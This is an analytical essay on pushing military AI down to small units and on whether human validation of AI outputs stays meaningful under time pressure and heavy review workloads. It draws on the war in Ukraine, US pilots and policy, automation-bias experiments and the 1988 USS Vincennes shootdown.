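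CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in 2025 that AI handled particular functions, such as recognition, tracking and navigation, but typically not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. In 2026, Bondar and Mande wrote that nobody had yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy. They are less consistent about Russia. They say it has come closest, with a drone called the V2U, but later in the same paper they describe it as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The cautious reading is that Russia has used highly autonomous drones in combat, but nobody has shown that they work reliably without people.

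Air defence leaves less time for a human check because the target approaches at speed. Ukraine has built faster interceptors with AI terminal guidance to counter Russia's jet-powered drones, The Strategist reports. It has also placed more than a dozen AI-driven anti-aircraft gun turrets near Kyiv, which fire on jet drones during their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). These systems are already fielded, but they are weak evidence about how much human validation remains, because a gun aimed by AI may or may not need a person to approve each burst.

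Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, has brought more information than AI models to small units. It combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into a shared picture that units can use directly. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that developers have kept changing it during the fighting, with updates arriving in days instead of months. Kreps calls Delta a top-down programme that developed under NATO sponsorship, whereas Bondar and Mande trace it to a digital map that volunteers drew up in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas, with functions added as units asked for them. The two accounts may describe different stages of its development.

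Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Defense AI Center that Ukraine's defence ministry opened in March 2026, told The Strategist that the AI in Delta's video module detects about 70 percent of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds. It therefore misses about 30 percent, so units still need people to watch the video. He gave no rate of false alarms, which matters more for the tractor's driver. He also counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front and more than 200 Ukrainian companies developing AI drones, but these totals don't measure how well the systems work. The Strategist notes that some early targeting systems were ineffective. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, wants standard tests of battlefield performance because buyers cannot easily compare the products.

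### The Pacific pilot and the American direction

The United States is mostly still running trials. Selvam became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025 and found that the Pentagon had designed its data systems in places with excellent networks and plenty of computing power. Selvam first asked senior leaders what they expected everyone to do, which produced about ten tasks. Selvam then took away people's computers until they could explain which tool they needed for which task.

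In 2026, Selvam and Amazon Web Services (AWS) worked out a plan to place small computing clusters with battalions, instead of larger ones that each serve a division of 20,000 or more. The small clusters need less power and should be harder to target. Commanders would decide in advance which tasks to give to people and which to AI agents. Joshua Hobgood of AWS gave the example of people doing six tasks out of ten and agents doing four. The original design assumed that units would have a connection until a conflict began and that most analysis would happen in the cloud. During the work, Hobgood and Selvam concluded that much smaller models could give good results in the field.

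This is a pilot, and one of its two architects sells cloud services to armed forces. Defense One also reports that US forces used some new data workflows in the war against Iran, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was referring to the War Data Platform, a central system that drew on some 4,000 data sources by May. Its use in the war does not show that battalion clusters work in combat. It is also unclear how the clusters will connect to the platform.

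GovCIO Media's *Inside Marine’s AI Digital Transformation Pilot in the Pacific* describes a separate Marine Corps Forces Pacific pilot to digitise processes and speed up the adoption of AI. The command is also testing a logistics tool. Its spokesperson told Defense One (2026) that collecting the data for a supply decision could take several days, and that the command wants to see whether software can compare the options in hours or less. Such a tool would help dispersed units even if the same officers still made every decision.

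President Donald Trump pushed for faster adoption of AI on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models widely available without delay. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum-25 and, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, revoked certain restrictions from Joe Biden's presidency. Finley (2026) notes in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* that some military leaders and Pentagon contractors were calling for guardrails at the time.

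The memorandum does not specify where in the chain of command AI should go. The most advanced models need data centres, and Trump also ordered a plan for more high-security computing facilities, so computing may become partly more centralised. The consequences for weapons depend more on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

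Trump's memorandum requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A drone that continues its attack after losing its link does not meet this definition for the last part of its flight, unless "as needed" allows an exception. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command". In context, this refers to obligations on free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, although Bondar and Mande read it as a general principle for military AI. It does not specify whether a platoon leader or a general is accountable for a drone that hits the wrong vehicle.

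### What small units gain

Resilience is the best reason for moving AI into small units and weapons. A battalion with its own computers keeps its AI when the network fails, and an enemy who wants to disable a whole division's AI has to find many small clusters. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) makes the related point that defence systems cannot count on access to central computing. The argument is strong for navigation, logistics and sorting sensor data, where an interruption is clearly harmful and a mistake can often be corrected. There is less evidence on how whole networks of such devices cope with an attack. *Cloud to Edge*, for example, measured the efficiency of small computers but did not evaluate the resilience of a system built from them.

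Small units also know things that headquarters does not. A platoon that has spent a month in a village may know which farmer's tractor looks like a launcher on a thermal camera. If its members can see the software's proposal and have time to reject it, they may validate it better than a distant staff officer. They are also the first to notice when a model stops working, as the Ukrainian soldiers were with the Russian camouflage.

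Software built around soldiers' needs also has a good record. Bondar and Mande credit Delta's success to its bottom-up development, and report that Russia has effectively shelved a centralised command system it had pursued for twenty years in favour of simpler tools that drone units asked for. They contrast this with the Pentagon's habit of starting from grand concepts that take years to reach users. This supports letting small units shape their tools, but letting a unit design its own map does not require giving it the authority to approve strikes.

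Sending machines forward also lets people stay farther from the fighting. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. A lost drone would have needed no rescue. Remote control already provides most of this benefit wherever the communications link holds.

### What is lost

A drone crew under fire usually cannot get a second opinion from another analyst, a lawyer or a different source of intelligence, as a headquarters can. Checking a vehicle with a neighbouring crew adds little evidence if both crews use the same model. Kreps warns that decision support can push decisions down to operators who act on AI prompts, or spread them across many points that produce competing recommendations. NATO officials have acknowledged that member states already apply different confidence thresholds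 to AI outputs, so the same image could lead one ally to fire and another to ask for human review.

A unit that loses its link to headquarters also loses information about the wider situation. A local model may identify an enemy vehicle correctly and still recommend a bad attack because it has no information about the special forces team next to the vehicle or the ceasefire due to start in an hour, both of which headquarters may know about. Local knowledge and headquarters' information cannot replace each other, so a unit that is cut off needs some rule about which attacks it may still carry out.

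The loss of records is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because it does not affect the engagement. Kreps argues that commanders cannot diagnose mistakes or improve their tactics without reliable logs, and recommends attaching the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation. Tools that units adopt without permission will not produce such records. Early in the war, Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, which scattered their communications across private chats. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024. An onboard model can leave no record at all. If a drone strikes a tractor after losing its link, investigators may have only the wreckage and the operator's memory of the last clear image, with no way to find out what the software detected between that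 image and the strike.

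## How reaction time and volume limit human checks

A person can check an AI output only if there is time, and time can be short for two reasons. An interceptor crew with a drone thirty seconds away has little time because the drone is fast. A targeting officer who has to approve 200 buildings before the end of a shift has little time because of the workload, even though the buildings will still be there tomorrow. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, would call the crew's shortage of time inherent and the officer's induced.

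Time for human review can be scarce because of the situation itself (inherent scarcity) or because an organisation produces more decisions than its people can review and expects them to keep up (induced scarcity). As an example of induced scarcity, Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports, based on anonymous sources, that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target in Gaza under pressure to match their software's pace.

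Short reaction times and high volume need different remedies. A commander cannot slow an incoming missile, but can assign more reviewers or have the software propose fewer targets. A convincing argument for quick approval in missile defence may therefore not apply to a list of buildings proposed as targets.

### Threats that arrive fast

The decision window is the time between learning of a situation and the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. For an approaching object, simple subtraction gives the part of the window that a person can use:

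Time for a person = distance ÷ speed − machine processing − time for the response to take effect − communication delay

The time until an object arrives is its distance divided by its speed. Machine processing takes up part of that time, as the sensors and software detect the object, track it and propose an identification. An interceptor also needs time to launch and fly to the object. Any referral to someone elsewhere adds a communication delay, which includes the time that person needs to pick up the request and reply.

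The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration and do not describe any real weapon.

| | Missile | Small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when first seen | 27 km | 1.2 km |
| Speed | 300 m/s | 40 m/s |
| Time until arrival | 90 s | 30 s |
| Machine processing | 20 s | 10 s |
| Time for the response to take effect | 25 s | 12 s |
| Left for a person on the spot | 45 s | 8 s |
| Left if a referral to headquarters takes 20 s | 25 s | None: the answer comes 12 s too late |

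The missile is more than seven times as fast as the drone but leaves the person more than five times as long to decide, because the sensors detect it much farther away. An officer could refer the missile to headquarters and still have 25 seconds left. A local operator may just have enough time to deal with the drone, but no procedure that depends on headquarters can work unless the crew detects it sooner. To allow a 20-second referral and leave eight seconds to decide, the crew would have to detect the drone at 2,000 metres instead of 1,200.

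Small changes in the threat can greatly change the time left for a human check, because processing and response times stay roughly the same. If the missile flew twice as fast, at 600 m/s, it would arrive in 45 seconds, and processing and response would leave no time for a human check. Earlier detection would give the operator more time. If the crew could see the drone at 2,400 metres, the operator would have 38 seconds instead of eight. Better sensors may therefore do more for human validation than a rule that requires it.

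The US Navy's defence of shipping in the Red Sea shows how little time a crew can have to decide whether to fire. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, which records a CBS broadcast of February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put the speed of the Houthis' anti-ship ballistic missiles at about 3,000 miles an hour, or some 80 kilometres a minute. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said his crew could see such missiles one to two minutes out, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide. Detection, tracking, preparation and the interceptor's flight would then take up at least three quarters of the time. A written CBS News report on the mission adds that the crew may also have to choose which weapon to use in those seconds.

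These figures show how long captains have to act, not how long a careful check takes. The American destroyers in the area had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles by then, so 9 to 15 seconds can be enough for a trained crew to act. Whether it is enough to catch a mistake depends on how ambiguous the object is. Very little except a missile flies towards a warship at five times the speed of sound, whereas a small drone at 40 m/s could belong to the enemy, a neighbouring unit or a journalist. The drone may therefore need a longer check than the missile, but in the illustrative case it gets a shorter one.

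A captain can prepare for some decisions before a missile is detected. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said in the broadcast that when his strike group first arrived, it would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and a missile would follow five or ten minutes later. A crew that recognises this pattern has minutes to confirm which ships and aircraft are nearby, but still only seconds to judge the missile itself. Far less time remained when another destroyer had to use its last-resort gun against a cruise missile about a mile away. At an assumed speed of 250 m/s, that missile was between six and seven seconds from the ship.

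Defenders also face attacks by many objects at once. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said at a conference in September 2026 that drones arrive "in mass" and that operators have only seconds (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). If five of the illustrative drones arrived together and one operator had to judge them all, the eight seconds would shrink to 1.6 seconds per drone. A second operator would allow more time per drone, but two operators judging a single drone would still have only eight seconds.

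The best argument that AI can strengthen human control also follows from the formula. If faster software cut processing for the drone from ten seconds to five, the force could give all five seconds to the human check, and the operator would have 13 seconds instead of eight.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that such gains in decision time hold up in practice. Their argument concerns nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact, but it also applies to shorter windows. A system that is highly accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular object. It may make mistakes that no human would make, so the operator cannot rely on intuition about where errors are likely. Its reasoning is also often opaque, so finding out why it labelled an object as hostile takes extra time. If the new software saved five seconds but its output took six more seconds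 to verify, the operator would have less time to decide.

This objection is strongest when the AI output replaces evidence that a person could have examined directly. It is weaker when the software only points a camera at the right part of the sky sooner, because the operator can then look at the object without first trusting a label. The objection also assumes that people verify the output. An operator who accepts it at once keeps all the time the software saved, but then there is no human check.

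### More decisions than people can review

Induced scarcity depends on the number of items, the number of reviewers and the hours they work. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 candidates a day, such as possible targets, supply requests or suspicious vehicles, and that a proper review of each takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours. Five reviewers on eight-hour shifts provide 40 hours, or 2.4 minutes per candidate.

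The headquarters can find 21 reviewers instead of five, which restores the ten minutes per candidate. It can keep five reviewers and have them check 240 candidates at that pace, leaving the other 760 for later or dropping them. Or it can ask for all 1,000 by the end of the shift and accept checks about a quarter as long as they should be. The last choice is the easiest to make without noticing, since nobody has to request more staff or explain a backlog.

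Faster software makes the problem worse if the staff stays the same size. JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, describes a small trial in which an AI agent produced a limited air plan within 30 seconds. Planners could use such a plan as a baseline and spend the time saved on scheduling and coordination between missions, which would leave more room for human judgement. But at that speed the software could also produce 120 plans in an hour, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take 20 hours. Whether the tool saves time or creates a backlog depends on how many plans the commander asks for.

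Tactical pushdown changes this calculation because it brings in more people. If the army spreads the same 1,000 candidates evenly over 50 small units, each with one reviewer on an eight-hour shift, every reviewer gets 20. If those 20 arrive evenly over the shift, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each, ten times as long as at headquarters. If all 20 arrive and need an answer within the same ten minutes, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each.

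| Arrangement for 1,000 candidates | Time per candidate |
|---|---|
| Five reviewers at headquarters | 2.4 minutes |
| 50 units with one reviewer each, even arrivals | 24 minutes |
| 50 units with one reviewer each, 20 urgent candidates in ten minutes | 30 seconds |
| 50 units whose reviewers can spare a tenth of their shift | 2.4 minutes |

Pushdown can therefore lengthen or shorten the review, and the daily total does not show which. The bunching matters only when the decisions are urgent. If the 20 candidates were parked trucks that would stay put until evening, the reviewer could spread them over the rest of the shift and still spend about 24 minutes on each. A burst of induced work becomes dangerous when there is also inherent scarcity. The two are likely to coincide at the tactical level, since an enemy attack produces many detections and leaves little time to review them.

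Most of the apparent advantage of distribution comes from having 50 reviewers instead of five. A headquarters with 50 reviewers would have the same 24 minutes per candidate and could cope better with a burst in one place. If one unit sent in 20 urgent candidates, 20 reviewers could take one each and spend the full ten minutes on it. Sharing the work would not help if every unit had its burst at the same time, as might happen in a large offensive. The 50 reviewers would then have ten minutes for 1,000 candidates, or 30 seconds per candidate again. Central reviewers also need a working link to the units, and they may lack the local knowledge that makes a unit's check worth having.

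A reviewer in a small unit probably has other duties too. A platoon leader also has to move the platoon, talk to neighbouring units and stay alive. One who can spare a tenth of an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for 20 candidates, or 2.4 minutes each, which is the same time per candidate as the five overworked reviewers at headquarters have. An armed force that justifies pushdown by the number of people who can check AI outputs needs to count how many minutes those people have free.

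Research on non-military robots shows the same difference between averages and bursts. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of how robots learn manual tasks, recorded how often a robot needed human help and estimated that one person looking after ten robots would have an average load of 8.5 to 30.8 percent, depending on the task. That suggests plenty of spare capacity, but the paper cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long each must wait. It proposes queuing the alerts and pausing each robot until help arrives. A laboratory robot can wait safely, but an incoming drone keeps flying while the operator deals with another alert.

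### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that researchers estimate it from activity time, during which a machine works usefully by itself, and interaction time, during which it needs the operator's attention. The simplest version divides activity time by interaction time. A drone that flies by itself for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of about ten. If the operator also has to spend two minutes validating what the drone found, the interaction takes two and a half minutes and the fan-out drops to two.

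Published figures for how many aircraft one operator can manage range from one to a hundred. US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), and in 2019 DARPA described at least one operator per aircraft as the military norm. Brinkmann reports that, after tests at NASA's Langley Research Center, researchers concluded that more than four aircraft per operator "would be problematic", although the limit depends on the operator's tasks. A NASA-sponsored working group also found that the number of aircraft alone does not determine the right ratio, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*

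*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its own question "Yes!" The figure of 100 comes from a DARPA exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which a single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed ground robots and small aircraft through a mock town. The team had written much of the mission plan beforehand. During the mission, the commander gave orders to groups, for example to survey the outside of a building, and software picked suitable robots, which planned their own routes.

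The team estimated the commander's mental workload throughout from body sensors and a model of visual demand. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent were in the overload range, and the commander completed the missions. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but it comes from only two commanders, both members of the team that entered the exercise.

The most important detail for human validation is that the robots identified things by reading printed tags. The organisers had placed the tags around the town to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and other objects, and a robot looked up each tag's meaning in a table. Nobody had to decide whether a figure in a doorway was holding a rifle or a broom, the sort of question that takes up a reviewer's time. If each of 100 robots sent the commander a question like that every ten minutes, the commander would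 have six seconds to answer each one and no time left to direct the swarm.

The timing of overload matters as well as its total amount. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". Even a few minutes of a long mission could include dozens of eight-second decisions. Overload is most likely when a lot is happening, which is probably when a wrong decision would do the most harm.

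A sudden increase in the number of machines can by itself make people less accurate at monitoring them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a screen. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. Accuracy fell in every comparison when the number rose by eight, and improved when it dropped by eight. Several participants described feeling stressed or panicked when the number jumped.

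The participants were members of the public recruited online, and watching coloured dots is very different from judging a target. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring while people work on new problems. Still, the result suggests that the calculation of 30 seconds per candidate in a burst is optimistic, because it holds only if the reviewer works as well ten minutes into a crisis as in calm conditions. Hunt and colleagues also reject a universal limit on swarm size, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

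Plans for large swarms usually assume that the machines will rarely need help. When they do, the operator may have to steer them by hand, which *HECTOR* (2026) warns works badly for large fleets because of the workload and delay. If a force has only enough crew for normal operation, one person may have to take over many machines just when the automation runs into something unexpected. According to *GURU*, DARPA has also demonstrated a commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, with communications down in some trials. A commander cannot check the aircraft's reports if a communications failure stops them from arriving.

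### Whether the faster side wins

Supporters of faster military AI argue that human checks take time and that the slower side loses. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo treats "speed wins" as a guiding principle, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo also requires monthly reports on how fast leading projects field AI and how long their operational cycles take. Barrett reported that panellists at the conference where Hiatt spoke warned of fast and reckless enemy AI agents that might not operate under the same oversight. Hiatt expects people to start inside the loop of counter-drone defence and eventually move outside it.

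The argument is sound for the drone at 1,200 metres. A 20-second referral takes too long to stop the drone from hitting, and if the enemy's drones become faster while the sensors stay the same, even the local operator's eight seconds will disappear. Requiring individual approval would then mean giving up the defence. Hiatt's company sells such defences and has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

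Even in air defence, however, firing quickly can waste missiles. Hiatt said the main worry for the officer in charge is running out of ammunition, rather than the price of each shot. In the first months of its Red Sea mission, the Navy fired about 100 missiles costing up to $4 million each, sometimes at drones worth about $10,000. A crew that fires at a false alarm has one missile fewer for the next real attack. A few seconds of checking can therefore save ammunition as well as protect friendly aircraft and civilians.

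Outside air defence, human review often takes up only a small part of the time an attack needs. Suppose an attack on a supply depot takes two hours from detection to impact, including planning, flight and a ten-minute human review. Removing the review would shorten the attack by only about 8 percent. If the depot will be there all week, saving those ten minutes would make no difference. Faster review changes the outcome only when the decision window would otherwise close before the reviewer finishes.

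Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* questions whether the faster tempo is always necessary and quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". Amoroso and colleagues go further and want designers to slow systems down where a person has to make a high-stakes judgement. Both treat much of the time pressure as something armed forces create and could reduce.

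Commanders do not always know in advance which decisions are urgent. A rocket launcher may stay in a wood for three days or leave in twenty minutes. Even when no single decision is urgent, a side that completes each planning cycle sooner may gain an advantage over a campaign, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Slow command has hurt armies. Project Ploughshares reports that Russia introduced Svod, a battlefield information system meant to speed up responses at lower levels, partly because its officers had failed to make timely decisions in individual engagements.

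This reply justifies quick access to information and enough reviewers to avoid a queue. It gives much less support to shortening each review, because a force can process 1,000 candidates sooner by adding people or by discarding the weakest candidates before anyone looks at them. When a target might leave, staff can estimate how long they have to act and review it first. If they treated every target as fleeting because some are, every target would get the shortest review.

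If superiors reward a shorter decision cycle and do not measure the quality of review, subordinates have a reason to rush the review of a parked truck as if it were an incoming missile. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns against "hasty or under-resourced decision-making" that results from a false idea of what AI can do. A commander could guard against this by recording how long each review took and how much time was available. If reviewers regularly spend 30 seconds on decisions that could have waited six hours, the time pressure comes from within the organisation, and the commander can end it.

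American officials tend to answer such worries by saying that a person is involved. A Defense Department official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Both statements can be true, because a person can be in the loop for all 1,000 decisions but have only 2.4 minutes for each.

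## What makes human validation effective

To catch an AI system's errors, the person validating its output needs enough time, information that does not come from the AI itself, knowledge of how the system tends to fail, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. Even with a full ten minutes for each candidate target, an officer can mistake a tractor for a rocket launcher and approve it if the screen shows only a map symbol.

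### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose software marks a tractor towing a long seed drill as a rocket launcher. The targeting officer has ten minutes to decide and can open the original video. In training, the officer learned that the model sometimes confuses farm machinery with launchers. The officer is allowed to reject the target, and the commander will not hold it against anyone. Under these conditions, the officer will probably notice the seed drill and reject the target.

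With only twenty seconds, the officer never opens the video. If there is no video, more time does not help, because the officer has nothing to compare the label with. An officer who has the video but does not know that the system can mistake farm machinery for launchers sees a long object on wheels next to a barn, which is roughly what a hidden launcher looks like. An officer without the authority to stop the strike may recognise the tractor and add a comment to the file, but somebody else can still approve the strike.

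Penalties are harder to spot because the officer's formal powers stay the same. If the commander asks every evening why the number of approved targets has dropped, the officer will probably start to approve the doubtful ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists similar causes of failed oversight: people move too fast, cannot access the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over verification. A person in the loop under such conditions may be "ornamental", to use Bode's term from *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025).

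### Counting the errors that remain

A simple calculation shows how much a check achieves:

Remaining error = AI error rate × share of errors the person misses

If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. A person who catches half of these errors approves the other 50, which is 5 percent of all outputs.

The formula leaves out correct outputs that the person rejects. Someone who rejects every output misses no errors but is useless as a checker. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of how well people use AI must measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. The table applies this to invented checkers and 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

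| Checker | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| Inattentive: catches 10% of errors, rejects 1% of correct outputs | 90 | 9 |
| Moderate: catches 50%, rejects 10% | 50 | 90 |
| Distrustful: catches 80%, rejects 40% | 20 | 360 |

Compared with no check, the moderate checker prevents 50 wrong approvals but loses 90 correct outputs, which is worthwhile if a wrong approval does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Replacing the moderate checker with the distrustful one prevents 30 more wrong approvals but loses 270 more correct outputs, so a wrong approval would have to do at least nine times as much harm. That may well be true of a strike on a building full of people. But if a missile is heading towards a ship, a wrong rejection could kill the crew, and even the moderate checker might be too cautious.

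The two terms in the formula also affect each other. Research that Lyell and Coiera reviewed in 2016 found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an update halves the AI's error rate from 10 to 5 percent, but the checker relaxes and misses 90 percent of errors instead of half, the number of wrong approvals per 1,000 recommendations falls only from 50 to 45. It would have fallen to 25 if the checker had stayed as attentive as before.

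### What experiments have found

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, would raise the share of errors that people miss. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how this bias depends on knowledge of AI. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could usually change their answer.

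People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are fairly small, though, and the percentages combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI but not how often that was a mistake.

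*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger deference. In its simulated drone missions, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

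When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed 58 percent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, 423 participants reversed 67 percent, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. This happened even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

Participants could think about the returning image for as long as they liked, but they could not see the symbol again. The experiments are therefore informative about people who have time but no independent information. They are less so about soldiers, because the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military target identification.

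Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the best comparison between future officers and civilians in *What is Human in Judgment*. They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them.

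The cadets evidently did better than the civilians, but the reason is unclear. West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but so may its selection of cadets or the timing of the test, which they took in 2025, after ChatGPT had arrived and three years after the civilians were tested. The study also cannot show how often the cadets rejected good advice, because it appears to group people who were right from the start and kept their answer with people who ignored a correction.

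By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel and found them averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is apparently the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

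This is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But willingness to approve differs from the ability to spot a wrong target, and the published summaries do not report how often participants did so. More detail may have helped participants judge the recommendation, or it may only have made the recommendation more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people accept its advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy over showing only its answer and confidence. A calm experiment also does not reproduce the pressure behind the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza.

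*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) suggests why independent information matters. In this Australian study, officer cadets watched video clips of a person approaching a friendly soldier and producing either a weapon or a harmless object, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct AI-style labels, some wrong labels and some none. The labels had no significant effect on 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets, but again found no significant effect.

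The cadets were not very reliable at identifying objects themselves, however. When someone in military clothing produced a rifle in the clear version and the label was wrong, the chance of a correct decision was about 94 percent in the researchers' model. When the object was a camera, it was 32 percent, so roughly two in three cadets would have shot a person holding a camera. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels made no significant difference either, but with samples this small, a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. About half of the labels were wrong, so ignoring them was a sensible strategy. Cadets might treat software that is right 95 percent of the time quite differently.

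Experts can defer to an AI even when they have the evidence in front of them. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 percent, but still misrated most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

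That result is worse than those of most research on experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own work, and suggests that many earlier participants, paid to do quick online tasks, had little reason to check. Knowing that a system can fail may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI when they classified tissue samples. The warning from Holbrook's robot was not enough. A warning is probably more useful when it describes the kind of error and the person has a way to look for it, as the targeting officer does with the tractor.

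### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that gathers radar data and helps the crew track and engage aircraft. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings, and crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although Aegis recorded it climbing.

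Accounts differ on whether Aegis misidentified the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Kreps writes that Aegis misidentified the aircraft, but adds that investigators found the system had performed as designed and that operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates the system's data from the identification of the aircraft. The altitude data were correct, but people on board misidentified the aircraft. This was therefore not automation bias, since trusting the system's altitude reading would have helped the crew.

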